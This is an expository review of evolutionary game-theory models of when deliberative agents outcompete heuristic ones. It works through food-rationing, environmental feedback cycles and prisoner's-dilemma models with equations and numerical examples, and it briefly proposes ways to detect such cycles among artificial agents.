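Heuristic agents and planners are both more likely to find food when more of the population are planners, because planners are slower. The average probability across the population is always ρ, so speed affects who finds food but not the total found. A heuristic agent's probability of finding food is always ρβ higher than a planner's.

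Food comes in units of 1. Eating an amount z in one step yields fitness z/(a + z), so returns diminish more steeply when a is smaller. With a = 0.15, an agent that eats a whole unit at once gains 0.87. If it spreads the unit evenly over five steps, it gains 0.57 in each, or 2.86 in total.

A heuristic agent eats each unit immediately, while a planner spreads it over the average wait until the next one. That wait is 1/p_D steps, so the planner eats p_D per step. The average fitness per step is therefore

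f_H = p_H/(1 + a) for a heuristic agent, and

f_D = p_D/(a + p_D) for a planner.

The different shapes of these two functions explain most of the model's behaviour. Heuristic agents' fitness rises linearly as they find more food, while planners' fitness rises steeply at first and then levels off. When planners spread, p_H and p_D increase by the same amount, because each agent has more slow rivals and fewer fast ones. Planners gain more fitness from this increase than heuristic agents do if they find little food, and less if they find plenty. With a = 0.15, the two gains are equal at p_D ≈ 0.265.

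### Four environments

Four combinations of richness and speed advantage, all with a = 0.15, produce four different outcomes. The table gives the fitness of each type when almost all agents are heuristic and when almost all are planners.

| ρ | β | Almost all heuristic: f_D, f_H | Almost all planners: f_D, f_H | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.400, 0.174 | 0.571, 0.261 | Planners take over |
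| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.615, 0.522 | 0.800, 0.835 | Coexistence at about 83% planners |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.063, 0.087 | 0.400, 0.165 | Bistability, with the threshold at about 6% planners |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.143, 0.435 | 0.769, 0.848 | Heuristic agents take over |

With ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, a lone planner finds food half as often as the heuristic agents around it, but has more than twice their fitness because it wastes so little. As planners spread, p_D rises from 0.1 to 0.2, which is still on the steep part of the curve, so the planners' lead widens from 0.23 to 0.31.

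With ρ = 0.6 and β = 0.6, p_D rises from 0.24 to 0.6, almost entirely on the flat part of the curve. Planners lead when they are rare, but as they spread, the extra food is worth less to them than to heuristic agents. Their lead disappears when they make up five sixths of the population. Planners then find food with probability 0.54 and heuristic agents with probability 0.90, and both have a fitness of 0.783.

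When ρ = 0.1 and β = 0.9, a lone planner among heuristic agents finds food only once in 100 steps, and even perfect rationing cannot make up for that. But p_D rises most steeply when planners are rare, so a few more planners greatly improve one another's prospects. The two types have equal fitness, about 0.091, when planners make up 5.7% of the population. Planners disappear below that share and take over above it.

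With ρ = 0.5 and β = 0.95, p_D rises from 0.025 to 0.5, passing through both parts of the curve. Planners start far behind and catch up quickly at first. When they make up half of the population, their fitness is 0.636, compared with 0.641 for heuristic agents. Then the curve flattens and planners fall further behind. Heuristic agents therefore win from any starting mixture, though only narrowly near an even split.

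This last outcome is sensitive to the speed advantage. If β falls from 0.95 to 0.92, planners do better than heuristic agents when they make up a middling share of the population, but still do worse when their share is low or high. They disappear if they start below 36% of the population, but from any higher start the population settles at 64% planners. Toupo and colleagues also found this combination of bistability and coexistence at moderately high values of both ρ and β.

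For other environments, the equations yield two simple conditions. A few planners can spread among heuristic agents if

β < (1 − ρ)/(1 + a − ρ),

and a few heuristic agents can spread among planners if

β > (1 − ρ)/(a + ρ).

The two types coexist when both conditions hold, which requires ρ above one half. The population is bistable when neither holds, which requires ρ below one half. If only one holds, the type that can spread usually takes over, with exceptions such as β = 0.92.

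The second condition also shows when established planners are safe. In this model β cannot exceed 1, because p_D would otherwise be negative when planners are rare. If ρ is below (1 − a)/2, which is 0.425 when a = 0.15, heuristic agents that start out rare cannot spread through a population of planners at any speed advantage the model allows. A poor environment therefore protects established planners, even if their rivals are too fast for planning to have evolved there from nothing.

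Planners benefit only from avoiding waste. As a increases, returns diminish less and there is less waste to avoid. Heuristic agents win from any starting mixture if ρβ exceeds (√(1 + a) − √a)², which falls from 0.469 at a = 0.15 to 0.2 at a = 0.8.

### When delayed feedback produces cycles

When ρ and β are fixed, the population always settles into a steady state. Toupo and colleagues then let both parameters change in response to the share of planners, with a delay.

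In Toupo and colleagues' first scenario, β moves towards x according to β′ = (x − β)/τ, where a larger τ means a longer delay. They suggest that populations with more planners may become denser, either because they are better fed or because self-control lets people live close together without violence. Higher density then gives fast agents more opportunities to take food from slow ones. The delay could arise because the additional children take time to grow into competing adults.

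With a = 0.8, planners take over if ρ is below 0.1. This is again (1 − a)/2, the richness below which heuristic agents cannot establish themselves even with β = 1. When ρ is between 0.1 and about 0.52, the shares oscillate indefinitely if the delay τ is long enough. The shortest delay that produces cycles anywhere in this range is about 104 time units. For comparison, with ρ = 0.2 and no speed advantage, planners would need about 49 units to grow from 10% to 90% of the population. Cycles therefore require the environment to respond slowly compared with selection. With a shorter delay, or with ρ above 0.52, the population settles at a stable mixture. Heuristic agents can never take over in this scenario, because their speed advantage fades as planners become rare.

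The second scenario keeps β fixed and lets ρ move towards x, so planners enrich the environment for everyone. With a = 1.5, the two types coexist if β is below about 0.25, and heuristic agents take over if it is above 0.4. For β between these values, cycles occur only if the delay exceeds roughly 450 time units. Planners can never take over here, because if all agents planned, ρ would approach 1, agents would find food at almost every step and rationing would be useless.

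When returns diminish more steeply (a = 0.5), some combinations of speed advantage and delay can lead to lasting oscillation, a stable mixture or a takeover by heuristic agents, depending on where the population starts. Toupo and colleagues also simulated a third scenario, in which both ρ and β respond to planners. Cycles appeared again as long as neither delay was too short.

In Tomlin and colleagues' simulations of growing populations, deliberation rose and declined once and then settled, whereas Toupo and colleagues found that crowding can cause endless cycles. The difference may come from the delay, since population size in the simulations began to respond in the very next generation. But Toupo and colleagues do not model population size directly. They assume that planners increase their rivals' speed advantage, while in the simulations this increase results from population growth.

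### How much depends on the assumptions

Both models assume that heuristic agents win contests. Without this assumption, planners would always outcompete them in Toupo and colleagues' model, because with β = 0 both types find the same amount of food and planners use it better whenever ρ is below 1. Tomlin and colleagues found qualitatively similar results when the heuristic agent didn't win every contest, as long as its chance of winning was above one half. This check still assumes that speed is an advantage.

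The size of the advantage matters more in some environments than in others. With a = 0.15 and ρ = 0.6, heuristic agents can enter a population of planners only if β exceeds 0.53. With ρ = 0.9, a β of 0.1 is enough. Neither team estimated ρ or β for a real population. The review *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* offers some support for the general idea, citing animal research that suggests impulsive choice may be adaptive when competition for resources is high.

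Planners may also benefit from contact with heuristic agents. Mosleh, Kyker and colleagues (2020), in *Globalization and the rise and fall of cognitive control*, give the example of people who profit by selling alcohol, drugs or low-quality news to impulsive consumers. They used a model to compare agents that meet only their neighbours with agents that meet the whole population. When contact with heuristic agents lowered planners' payoffs, meeting the whole population reduced the average level of deliberation. When contact raised their payoffs, meeting the whole population could increase that level somewhat, though much heuristic behaviour remained.

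A second assumption favours planners, because both models give them the best possible plan. Tomlin and colleagues acknowledge that real agents almost certainly can't do the calculation their model requires, although they cite evidence that simpler methods can come close to the optimum. Toupo and colleagues' planners eat exactly the same amount in every step, which is the most efficient way to use a given average supply. In practice, the time between finds varies. An agent with a 20% chance of finding food in each step will wait more than five steps for food about a third of the time, so it would sometimes run out unless it had built up a reserve.

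The prediction that planners survive in rich environments depends on their planning almost perfectly. In the equations, perfect planners make up 83% of the population when ρ = 0.6 and β = 0.6, but their share falls to 40% if their plans achieve only 90% of the ideal fitness, and at 80% they die out. The prediction for poor environments with moderate competition is much more secure. With ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, planners would take over even if their plans achieved only half the ideal fitness.

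The results do not require heuristic agents to eat everything at once, a crude rule that wastes most of a meal and that natural selection could improve. Tomlin and colleagues ran additional simulations in which each agent ate until it reached a target energy level, which evolved over generations, and could also draw on its store. Deliberation still rose and fell as populations grew, and cycles still occurred when deliberation enriched the environment. The results do depend on deliberation adjusting faster than an inherited rule can evolve.

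Toupo and colleagues' formula for p_H can give a probability above 1. With ρ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, for example, a heuristic agent among planners would find food with a probability of 1.2. This does not happen in any of the four environments above. In other environments with ρ below 1, capping the probability at 1 would not change which type has the higher fitness, because a heuristic agent that finds food in every step has a fitness of 1/(1 + a), which is more than a planner can achieve if it sometimes finds nothing. The cap would therefore change how fast the shares move, and could change the size of large swings, but it would not change where the shares settle or the conditions under which cycles first appear.

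Toupo and colleagues argue that their simplifications did not distort the results, because the more complex simulations behave similarly. That similarity is reasonable evidence that the results do not depend on sorting agents into two pure types, but weaker evidence about contests or optimal planning, because both models make the same assumptions about them and the teams shared two members, David Rand and Jonathan Cohen. Rand and colleagues later acknowledged that both models rest on assumptions specific to choices between consuming now and saving for later.

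Neither model lets an agent decide when to deliberate. Tomlin and colleagues' agents use the same C whether they are alone with their food or facing a rival, unlike the hermit crabs that inspect a shell carefully only when no competitor is near. An agent that ate quickly when challenged and planned at other times could avoid most of the contests that planners lose. Tomlin and colleagues propose studying deliberators that switch to faster rules under competition, but note that this may have drawbacks, such as using extra energy.

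## Why can the success of deliberation undo itself?

When an environment responds slowly to the planners in it, planning can rise and fall indefinitely, as Toupo and colleagues found for agents that eat or ration food. Rand and colleagues built a more general model without food. It includes only a fixed penalty for deliberating, an extra penalty that heuristic rivals impose, and an environment that gets easier as deliberation spreads. The model still produces cycles, and it is simple enough to show exactly when they occur.

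### The minimal model

Let x be the share of deliberative agents. The fitness of each type is

f_D = 1 − c − w(1 − x) for a deliberative agent, and

f_H = 1 − p for a heuristic agent.

A perfectly fitted action is worth 1. A deliberating agent loses a fixed amount c, plus a further w if all the other agents are heuristic, or proportionally less if fewer are. A heuristic agent loses p because its rule doesn't fit the circumstances. p is close to 1 in a harsh, unstable environment and close to 0 where almost any habit works.

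The share x follows the replicator equation, while p drifts towards the current share of heuristic agents:

x′ = x(1 − x)(p − c − w(1 − x)),

p′ = ((1 − x) − p)/τ.

The lag, τ, measures how slowly the environment responds. If x stayed constant, p would move about 63% of the way to its new value in time τ.

Rand and colleagues assume that deliberators invent things that make life more predictable, while heuristic agents erode these gains through overuse. Mosleh and colleagues give the example of irrigation, which makes harvests depend less on the weather and so reduces the need to stockpile food. The improvement raises only the heuristic agents' payoff, f_H, so the deliberators' inventions give their rivals an advantage. A benefit that raised everyone's payoff equally would not change each type's share of the population.

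### When each type can spread

The environment stops changing when p = 1 − x. The shares stop changing when one type is absent or both have the same fitness. This gives three resting points:

- x = 0 and p = 1, with only heuristic agents in the harshest environment;
- x = 1 and p = 0, with only deliberators in the easiest one;
- x* = (1 − c − w)/(1 − w) and p* = c/(1 − w), with both types present.

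Substituting 1 − x for p in the condition for equal fitness, p = c + w(1 − x), and solving for x gives the mixed point.

A lone deliberator among heuristic agents earns 1 − c − w, while they earn nothing because p = 1. Deliberation can therefore spread when it is rare only if c + w is below 1. In a population of deliberators, p is 0, so a heuristic newcomer earns 1 while the deliberators earn only 1 − c. In this model, deliberation can never permanently take over if c is above 0.

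The success of deliberation undoes itself only if deliberators can make the environment so easy that p falls below c, making flexibility worth less than its cost. Otherwise, heuristic newcomers would always earn less than an established population of deliberators.

### Why the lag matters

Suppose the share of deliberators is slightly above x*, by an amount ξ. They face fewer heuristic rivals, which immediately increases their advantage by wξ. The environment also becomes easier, which eventually reduces their advantage by ξ, but only after a delay. The immediate effect pushes the population away from the mixture, and the delayed one pulls it back. For small ξ, the two equations combine into

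ξ″ + (1/τ − w·x*(1 − x*))ξ′ + (x*(1 − x*)(1 − w)/τ)ξ = 0.

This is the equation for a weight on a spring, and the first bracket acts as friction. When it is positive, oscillations die out and the population settles at the mixture. When it is negative, they grow into a limit cycle. The critical lag is the value of τ at which the bracket equals zero:

τ* = 1/(w·x*(1 − x*)) = (1 − w)²/(c·w·(1 − c − w)).

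In Rand and colleagues' main example, c = 0.5 and w = 0.15. The two costs add up to 0.65, so deliberators can spread. The mixture has x* = 0.35/0.85 ≈ 0.41, and the critical lag is 0.7225/0.02625 ≈ 27.5. They set the lag at 50, so the population cycles.

If w = 0, nothing pushes the population away from the mixture, and no lag is long enough to cause cycles. For a given w, the critical lag is shortest when c = (1 − w)/2, where it equals 4/w. With w = 0.15, the critical lag is 26.7 at c = 0.425 but 120 at c = 0.05, because the balance point then has so few heuristic agents. Rand and colleagues say that cycles need the least lag when c is small and w is large, but the formula shows that they need a longer lag when c is very small.

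### One complete cycle

Solving the equations numerically for this example gives a cycle that lasts about 136 units of time.

| Time | Share of deliberators | p | Average fitness | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.65 | 0.35 | Deliberators at their rarest |
| 37 | 19% | 0.81 | 0.23 | Environment at its harshest |
| 71 | 97% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Deliberators at their most common |
| 98 | 66% | 0.34 | 0.52 | Environment at its easiest |
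| 106 | 20% | 0.37 | 0.58 | Average fitness at its highest |
| 136 | 0.6% | 0.65 | 0.35 | Deliberators at their rarest again |

Deliberators begin to spread once p exceeds 0.65, but at first there are too few of them to stop the environment from getting worse. Their share then rises from 19% to 97% in about 34 units of time. At the end of that rise, p is still 0.50 because the environment responds with a lag. If it responded immediately, p would be down to 0.03, and deliberators would have lost their advantage long before their share reached 97%.

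At that point the two types have equal fitness, but the environment keeps improving because most agents still deliberate. Heuristic agents then have higher fitness and take over. Average fitness peaks when only a fifth of the population deliberates, because most agents then benefit from an easy environment without giving up fitness to maintain it. As the environment deteriorates, average fitness falls from 0.58 to a low of about 0.21. Rand and colleagues treat average fitness as a proxy for population size, so they interpret this rise and fall as a boom followed by a crash.

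Over a complete cycle, deliberators make up 41% of the population on average, the same as at the resting point. Because the shares end where they began, the deliberators' advantage must average zero, so p and 1 − x must have the same average. Average fitness over the cycle is also the same as at the resting point, 0.41, but the cycle puts deliberators at risk of extinction when they are rare.

The replicator equation leaves out this danger because a share never reaches zero under it. In a population of 1,000, a share of 0.6% is six agents, and a few unlucky deaths could remove them all. In a population of 100, it is less than one agent. Longer lags make the low point much lower. With τ = 100, the share falls well below one in ten thousand. Rand and colleagues accept that a real population might lose deliberation at the end of a downswing, though mutation or migration could bring it back.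 If neither did, p would rise to 1 and the remaining heuristic agents would earn nothing.

### Five variations

Rand and colleagues changed the model in five ways and found cycles each time. In the Two-lag Model, the harm that heuristic rivals do also lags behind changes in their numbers. Cycles appeared when this harm had a lag of 10 and the environment had a lag of 50. The environment must respond much more slowly than the harm does, because the effect that moves the population away from the mixture has to act well before the effect that returns it.

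In the Consumption Model, a deliberator's loss from competition depends on how much heuristic agents consume as well as how many there are, so the loss becomes w(1 − p)(1 − x). In the harshest environment, heuristic agents have nothing to consume. A lone deliberator then loses only c and can spread whenever c is below 1, however large w is. The condition that c + w must be below 1 therefore depends on how one models competition, but the cycles do not.

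The Threshold Model replaces gradual change with a tipping point. The environment improves only while the deliberators' combined payoff, x·f_D, exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is above 1 − c, even a population of only deliberators cannot improve the environment, so deliberation remains necessary and takes over permanently.

This version can also produce cycles when w is negative, meaning that deliberators profit from heuristic agents, for example by selling to them. In the other versions that Rand and colleagues analysed mathematically, a negative w allowed coexistence but no cycles. The cycles with negative w require the environment to respond quickly instead of slowly. When the environment gets harsher, heuristic agents have less to spend, so deliberators earn less from them and invest less in improvements, which makes the environment harsher still. A quick response strengthens this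 spiral.

In the Multiprocess Agent Model, each of 100 agents deliberates with its own probability, rather than belonging to one of two pure types, and sometimes copies an agent with higher fitness. Rand and colleagues tried lags of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and the population changed from a steady mixture to oscillation as the lag grew. Only one agent can change its strategy in each step, so each agent gets about 100 chances to change over 10,000 steps.

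In the Variable Population Size Model, the environment can support 30 agents plus the sum of all the agents' probabilities of deliberating. It can support 60 agents if they deliberate half the time and 300 if they deliberate 90% of the time. The number of agents rose and fell with deliberation, which confirms that the booms and crashes do not come from using average fitness as a stand-in for population size.

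These checks show that the cycles do not depend on the exact equations. But every version assumes that a successful population of deliberators can make flexibility almost worthless, so the checks do not test this central assumption.

### Coexistence without cycles

Deliberation can reduce its own value without causing cycles. Wolf, van Doorn and Weissing (2008), in *Evolutionary emergence of responsive and unresponsive personalities*, modelled animals that choose between two feeding patches. The environment has two equally likely states. In one, the patches contain 0.8 and 0.2 units of food per animal in the population, and in the other they contain 0.3 and 0.7. Animals in the same patch share its food equally. A responsive animal gives up 0.2 units to learn the state before choosing, while an unresponsive one chooses each patch with a fixed probability.

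A lone responsive animal gains about 0.5 from this information. As more animals respond, they crowd into the better patch, and when 32% of the population is responsive the gain has fallen to 0.2, which just offsets the payoff an animal gives up to get the information. If half the population responded, both patches would yield the same payoff in each state and the information would be worthless. Wolf and colleagues simulated 5,000 animals, and the population reached the predicted mixture whether all or none of them were responsive at first.

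The population settles because crowding immediately reduces the gain from responsiveness. The food supply does not depend on how earlier animals behaved, so responsiveness cannot keep spreading through an advantage it has already begun to remove.

This model also shows how a strategy can spread while making the whole population worse off. The two patches together always contain one unit of food per animal, so better information changes who gets the food without adding to it. If no animal responds, each gets 1 unit on average. At the stable mixture, each nets about 0.94 because gathering information uses up the difference.

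Wolf and colleagues also explain why some individuals might be consistently responsive. If responding once makes it even slightly easier to respond again, selection favours animals that respond in both situations or in neither. This gives some support to models that divide a population into two fixed types.

Cavailles, Kuzmics and Grube (2025), in *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli*, reached a similar result for animals choosing between a steady food source and a variable one. There is a single stable mixture, and under the replicator equation the population moved towards it from every starting point in the cases they plotted. If the variable source contains either half or twice as much food as the steady one and information is almost free, a third of the animals respond to its state, a third always choose the steady source, and a third always choose the variable one.

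Less reliable information makes responsive animals more common in this model. If each responsive animal has a 10% chance of misreading the state, their share rises from 33% to 42%, because it takes more of them to offset those that go to the wrong source. This holds only if their mistakes are independent. Cavailles and colleagues did not study cases where all the animals receive the same misleading signal.

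### Local and global connections

In Rand and colleagues' model, every agent can affect and copy every other. Mosleh and colleagues placed 100 agents in a ring and varied whom each agent meets, whom it can copy, and whose deliberation makes its environment easier. Each of these could involve either the whole population or only immediate neighbours, which gave eight combinations.

A shared environment always reduced deliberation, because heuristic agents everywhere benefited from improvements they had not helped to make. When contact with heuristic agents was harmful, the population whose three connections were all local deliberated substantially more than any of the other seven populations.

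When agents copied only their neighbours, clusters of similar agents formed. An agent's neighbours were 65 percentage points more likely to share its strategy than agents elsewhere were if the environment was local, and 70 to 74 points more likely if it was shared. Mosleh and colleagues found this surprising, since local interaction is usually what lets different strategies persist in models of cooperation. The difference arises because an agent beside deliberators in a local environment does better by not deliberating, which breaks up the clusters, whereas a shared environment gives every agent the same incentive.

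Mosleh and colleagues then added a lag between deliberation and its effect on the environment. Longer lags produced larger swings in every combination, but local copying needed a longer lag to produce swings of the same size. With local copying, clusters peaked at different times and partly cancelled each other out, and a successful strategy took longer to spread around the ring. With global copying, the whole population moved in step, which Mosleh and colleagues warn leaves fewer pockets of deliberators from which deliberation could recover after a crash. Their simulations did not test whether deliberation could be lost permanently, because in 1% of updates an agent adopted a random new strategy.

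### The rise and fall of societies

Rand and colleagues suggest that this mechanism may have contributed to the collapse of technologically advanced societies, and cite research on the Maya lowlands and Mesa Verde. They present the idea as speculation and call the empirical evidence "at best suggestive". Their new idea is that innovators may use their own inventions wisely and still create conditions in which less careful people flourish.

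The model shows that such a collapse is possible but gives little reason to think that any particular society collapsed this way. Rand and colleagues did not estimate c, w or τ for a historical population, and drought or overuse by the innovators themselves could produce the same rise and fall in numbers. The order of events could help distinguish these explanations. In the cycle above, deliberation peaks first, then the environment, and average fitness last, whereas a drought could cause a crash without any earlier decline in deliberation.

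That order would be hard to establish from archaeological remains. Rand and colleagues treat advanced technology as likely evidence of deliberation, but in their model the benefits of technology outlast the dominance of the people who created it. Archaeologists could therefore infer from irrigation canals that people once planned carefully, but not when they stopped.

Rand and colleagues' modern example, antibiotic overuse, fits their model only in part. Overuse can breed resistant bacteria faster than researchers can develop new drugs, which resembles the difference in speed that causes cycles. But resistant infections also harm careless users, so resistance reduces the share of careful users only if it harms careful users more, as Rand and colleagues suggest it does.

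### Detecting the feedback among artificial agents

The same feedback could arise among artificial agents if, for example, deliberative agents wrote tools or recorded solutions that simpler agents could reuse with little computation. To detect it, researchers would first need to track how the share of agents that deliberate changes over time, preferably by measuring the computation behind each decision instead of relying on product labels. The average share would not be enough, because it is the same whether the share cycles or stays at its resting point.

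Researchers would also need to measure p separately from the cost of thinking. They could give the same two agents, one fixed-rule and one deliberative, a fresh sample of current tasks at regular intervals and compare their results before subtracting computing costs. Both agents would have to remain unchanged, because an improvement in the fixed rule could otherwise look like an easier environment. Researchers could then find c and w by measuring the deliberators' costs among different numbers of heuristic rivals.

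If p falls as deliberation spreads, deliberators may not be the cause, since a software supplier might have simplified the tasks at the same time. Researchers could test this by running several copies of the environment, holding deliberators at 20% of the population in some and 80% in others, and comparing how p changes. If p did not diverge between the two groups, there would be no feedback of this kind. If it did, they could estimate τ from the time it took.

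That estimate means little unless we know how quickly operators replace agents that perform badly. In Mosleh and colleagues' account, decisions take minutes or hours, changes of strategy take months or years, and changes in the environment usually take longer still. Operators can copy software much faster than people change their habits. If the shares responded ten times as fast to the same difference in payoff, the critical lag in Rand and colleagues' example would fall from 27.5 to 2.75 units of time. An environment that changes too quickly to cause cycles among people might therefore cause them among artificial agents.

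Researchers would have to observe more than one rise and fall, because a population with a shorter lag can also overshoot a few times before it settles. They would also have to check whether p ever falls below the cost of deliberating. If p levels off above that cost even when nearly all agents deliberate, deliberators can improve the environment without being outcompeted.

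## Does deliberation survive in games of cooperation?

Flexible thinking can help an agent use food well, but it can also help the agent recognize when to exploit a partner. The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players either cooperates, giving up c to provide the other with a larger benefit b, or defects and does neither. If they meet only once, each player saves c by defecting, whatever the other does. Two players who reason this way gain nothing, although each would have gained b − c if both had cooperated. If they meet repeatedly, a player who defects may lose the partner's cooperation in later rounds, so a player can gain more by cooperating.

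### Paying to find out which game it is

*Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (Bear and Rand, 2016) models agents that play a repeated game with probability p and a one-shot game otherwise, without knowing at first which one they are in. An agent can respond by intuition, taking the same action in both games, or deliberate, giving up some payoff to find out which game it is in and choose accordingly. The amount it must give up varies randomly between encounters, with every value from zero to some maximum equally likely. Each agent inherits an intuitive response, a response to each game after deliberating, and a threshold T, the most payoff it will give up to deliberate.

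The agent's average payoff per round depends on the game:

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the partner cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | b − c | −c | b | 0 |
| Repeated | b − c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the repeated game, a cooperator stops cooperating once its partner defects. The game goes on indefinitely, so a single round of exploitation doesn't affect the average payoff.

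An agent that cooperates by intuition benefits from deliberating only if the game turns out to be one-shot, because it can then defect and save c. It must decide whether to deliberate before it knows the game, so it expects to save c(1 − p). It should therefore deliberate whenever the cost is below

T = c(1 − p).

Selection favours one of two strategies. Intuitive defectors always defect and never deliberate. Dual-process cooperators cooperate by intuition, deliberate when the cost of deliberating is below a threshold T, and defect if they discover that the game is one-shot. Deliberation never increases cooperation in either strategy.

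In *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017) find that a population of intuitive defectors can always resist rare newcomers, because cooperating with defectors earns nothing. A population of dual-process cooperators can resist them only if p is above c/b. Otherwise, cooperating by intuition loses more in one-shot games than it gains in repeated ones. When both populations are stable, Bear and colleagues expect selection to favour the strategy that earns more in an evenly divided population, and they report that simulations of random evolution support this.

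With b = 4, c = 1 and a maximum payoff deduction of 1 for deliberating, the favoured strategy changes at p ≈ 0.30. Below that, agents never deliberate, even when the deduction is almost zero. Just above it, they deliberate in about 70% of encounters. This share falls to 10% at p = 0.9, because there are few one-shot games left to detect.

### A numerical case

Suppose 60% of encounters are repeated, with the other values unchanged. The threshold is 0.4, so a dual-process cooperator deliberates in 40% of encounters. Each deliberation reduces its payoff by 0.2 on average, which comes to 0.08 per encounter. The table compares its payoffs with those of an intuitive defector and of an intuitive cooperator, which always cooperates and never deliberates.

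| Payoff to | Against a dual-process cooperator | Against an intuitive cooperator | Against an intuitive defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-process cooperator | 2.44 | 3.08 | −0.32 |
| Intuitive cooperator | 2.36 | 3.00 | −0.40 |
| Intuitive defector | 0.96 | 1.60 | 0 |

The dual-process cooperator earns 0.08 more than the intuitive cooperator, whoever the partner is. Deliberation therefore spreads through a population of intuitive cooperators until everyone uses it, and the average payoff falls from 3.00 to 2.44. The payoff deducted for deliberating accounts for only 0.08 of this loss. The other 0.48 is lost because players stop cooperating in one-shot games.

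Against intuitive defectors, dual-process cooperators disappear if they start below about 18% of the population and take over if they start above it. They need enough partners who will cooperate in repeated games, and deliberating cannot make up for the lack of such partners when nearly everyone defects.

### Could defectors deliberate in order to cooperate?

An intuitive defector could deliberate and switch to cooperation in repeated games. This helps only if its partner also cooperates, and a partner of the same kind cooperates only after deliberating. Suppose p = 0.2 and everyone deliberates when the cost is below 0.8. The best threshold for an individual is then 0.48, because its partner often fails to deliberate. Once everyone adopts 0.48, the best threshold falls to 0.29, and so on down to zero. Bear and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

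The race depends on the assumption that the payoff lost by deliberating is equally likely to take any value up to the maximum. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) shows that with other distributions, selection can favour dual-process defectors, which defect by intuition but use deliberation to cooperate when future rounds make cooperation worthwhile.

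Suppose, for example, that thinking is free half the time and costs 1 the rest. Dual-process defectors deliberate whenever it is free, so both partners deliberate in a quarter of encounters. With p = 0.2, they earn 0.2 × 0.25 × 3 = 0.15 on average from one another, while an intuitive defector earns nothing. The race stops because agents have no reason to give up free deliberation. In this population, deliberation raises cooperation, and the agents that never deliberate disappear.

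Given this objection, Bear and Rand's conclusion that evolution never favours deliberation that increases cooperation does not hold in general. Mosleh and Rand (2018), in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, accept that the distribution matters and recommend studying other distributions. An artificial agent with idle computing capacity might often give up almost nothing by deliberating, and its situation would then be closer to the example than to the original model.

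### Mistaken deliberation and discerning intuition

The original model also assumes that deliberation always identifies the game correctly and that intuition cannot distinguish the games at all. Bear and colleagues relaxed both assumptions. If deliberation is sometimes wrong, a dual-process cooperator may defect in a repeated game and lose b − c. An error rate of 10% lowers the threshold at p = 0.6 from 0.40 to 0.18. At that error rate, when more than 75% of encounters are repeated, deliberation is not worthwhile even at zero cost, and the agents become intuitive cooperators.

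Errors also make the threshold depend on the benefit b. With perfect deliberation, raising b from 4 to 6 has no effect on the threshold. With a 10% error rate, the same increase lowers the threshold at p = 0.6 from 0.18 to 0.06, because mistakes in repeated games lose more payoff. Agents then deliberate less and cooperate in 94% of one-shot games instead of 84%.

More accurate intuition can make agents deliberate more. When intuition identifies the game correctly 75% of the time, selection can favour what Bear and colleagues call dual-process attenders, which follow their intuition but sometimes deliberate to check it. At p = 0.25, the original model favours only intuitive defectors, whereas attenders deliberate whenever the cost of doing so is below about 0.34. Attenders benefit from deliberating even if their partner does not, because the partner's intuition produces cooperation in most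 repeated games. Their deliberation reduces cooperation in one-shot games and increases it in repeated ones.

Bear and colleagues compare the theory with a meta-analysis of 67 experiments with people, in which deliberation reduced cooperation in social dilemmas but had no effect where cooperation could be profitable. The evidence on time pressure is disputed. According to Mosleh and Rand, a replication by several laboratories raised doubts about whether hurrying people makes them cooperate, but 66% of its hurried participants did not answer in time. A later study solved this problem and again found more cooperation under time pressure.

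### Altruism and neighbours

Myrseth and Wollbrant, in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, object that altruists cannot survive in Bear and Rand's model. Altruists would cooperate in a one-shot game even after thinking it over, so in the model they earn less than agents that defect, and selection removes them. Myrseth and Wollbrant argue that a useful model of human cooperation must have at least one stable outcome with altruists, because people often help others without expecting anything in return.

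Dual-process cooperators help strangers at their own expense only when they haven't stopped to think. The objection is therefore right about deliberate altruism in a population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Mosleh and Rand's results suggest that this random mixing rules out deliberate altruism more than the division between intuition and deliberation does.

They placed 100 agents on networks where each agent played only with its neighbours and copied successful ones. Sparser networks let cooperation evolve even when repeated games were rarer, and reduced deliberation. This held for rings and three kinds of irregular network. When agents had fewer than b/c neighbours (four in these simulations), cooperation was favoured at every value of p. Sparse networks also made agents more likely to cooperate in one-shot games after deliberating.

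The explanation is that neighbours tend to have the same strategy. Suppose an agent's partner has an extra probability r of sharing its strategy. Deliberating more often still saves the agent c in one-shot games, but it also loses b with probability r, because the partner deliberates and defects more often too. The best threshold is then

T = (1 − p)(c − rb).

With b = 4, c = 1 and p = 0.6, it falls from 0.40 to 0.24 when r = 0.1, and to zero when r = 0.25. Deliberation disappears at that point because exploiting a partner is no longer worthwhile.

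### When deliberation protects cooperation

Bear and Rand's agents know nothing about their partners before they act. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, players can first see whether a partner signals or stays silent, but the reasoning needed to use this information or to send a misleading signal reduces their payoff.

Simulations of 2,500 players on a lattice, each with four neighbours, produced cycles that started among silent defectors:

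- Conditional cooperators signal and cooperate only with others who signal. Defectors cannot exploit them, and they benefit from cooperating with one another.
- Unconditional cooperators then spread because they cooperate just as well in this population without a reasoning cost.
- Silent players who defect against signallers but cooperate with other silent players exploit the unconditional cooperators.
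- Silent defectors exploit these players in turn, which restores the starting point.

Whether deliberation supports or undermines cooperation depends on the stage. On the lattice, conditional cooperators surround clusters of unconditional cooperators and keep defectors away from them. The heuristic agents therefore depend on their deliberative neighbours without sharing the burden of reasoning.

If the penalty for reasoning is too high, all the deliberative strategies die out. The remaining players always cooperate or always defect, and the game becomes an ordinary prisoner's dilemma in which defectors do better. But unconditional cooperators are most common at a moderate penalty, which suppresses deceptive strategies while still letting conditional cooperators survive.

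These results require both local interaction and occasional random changes of strategy. Cooperation peaked when about one update in a thousand was random. When everyone could meet everyone else, cooperation failed completely without random changes and rose only slightly with them.

### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

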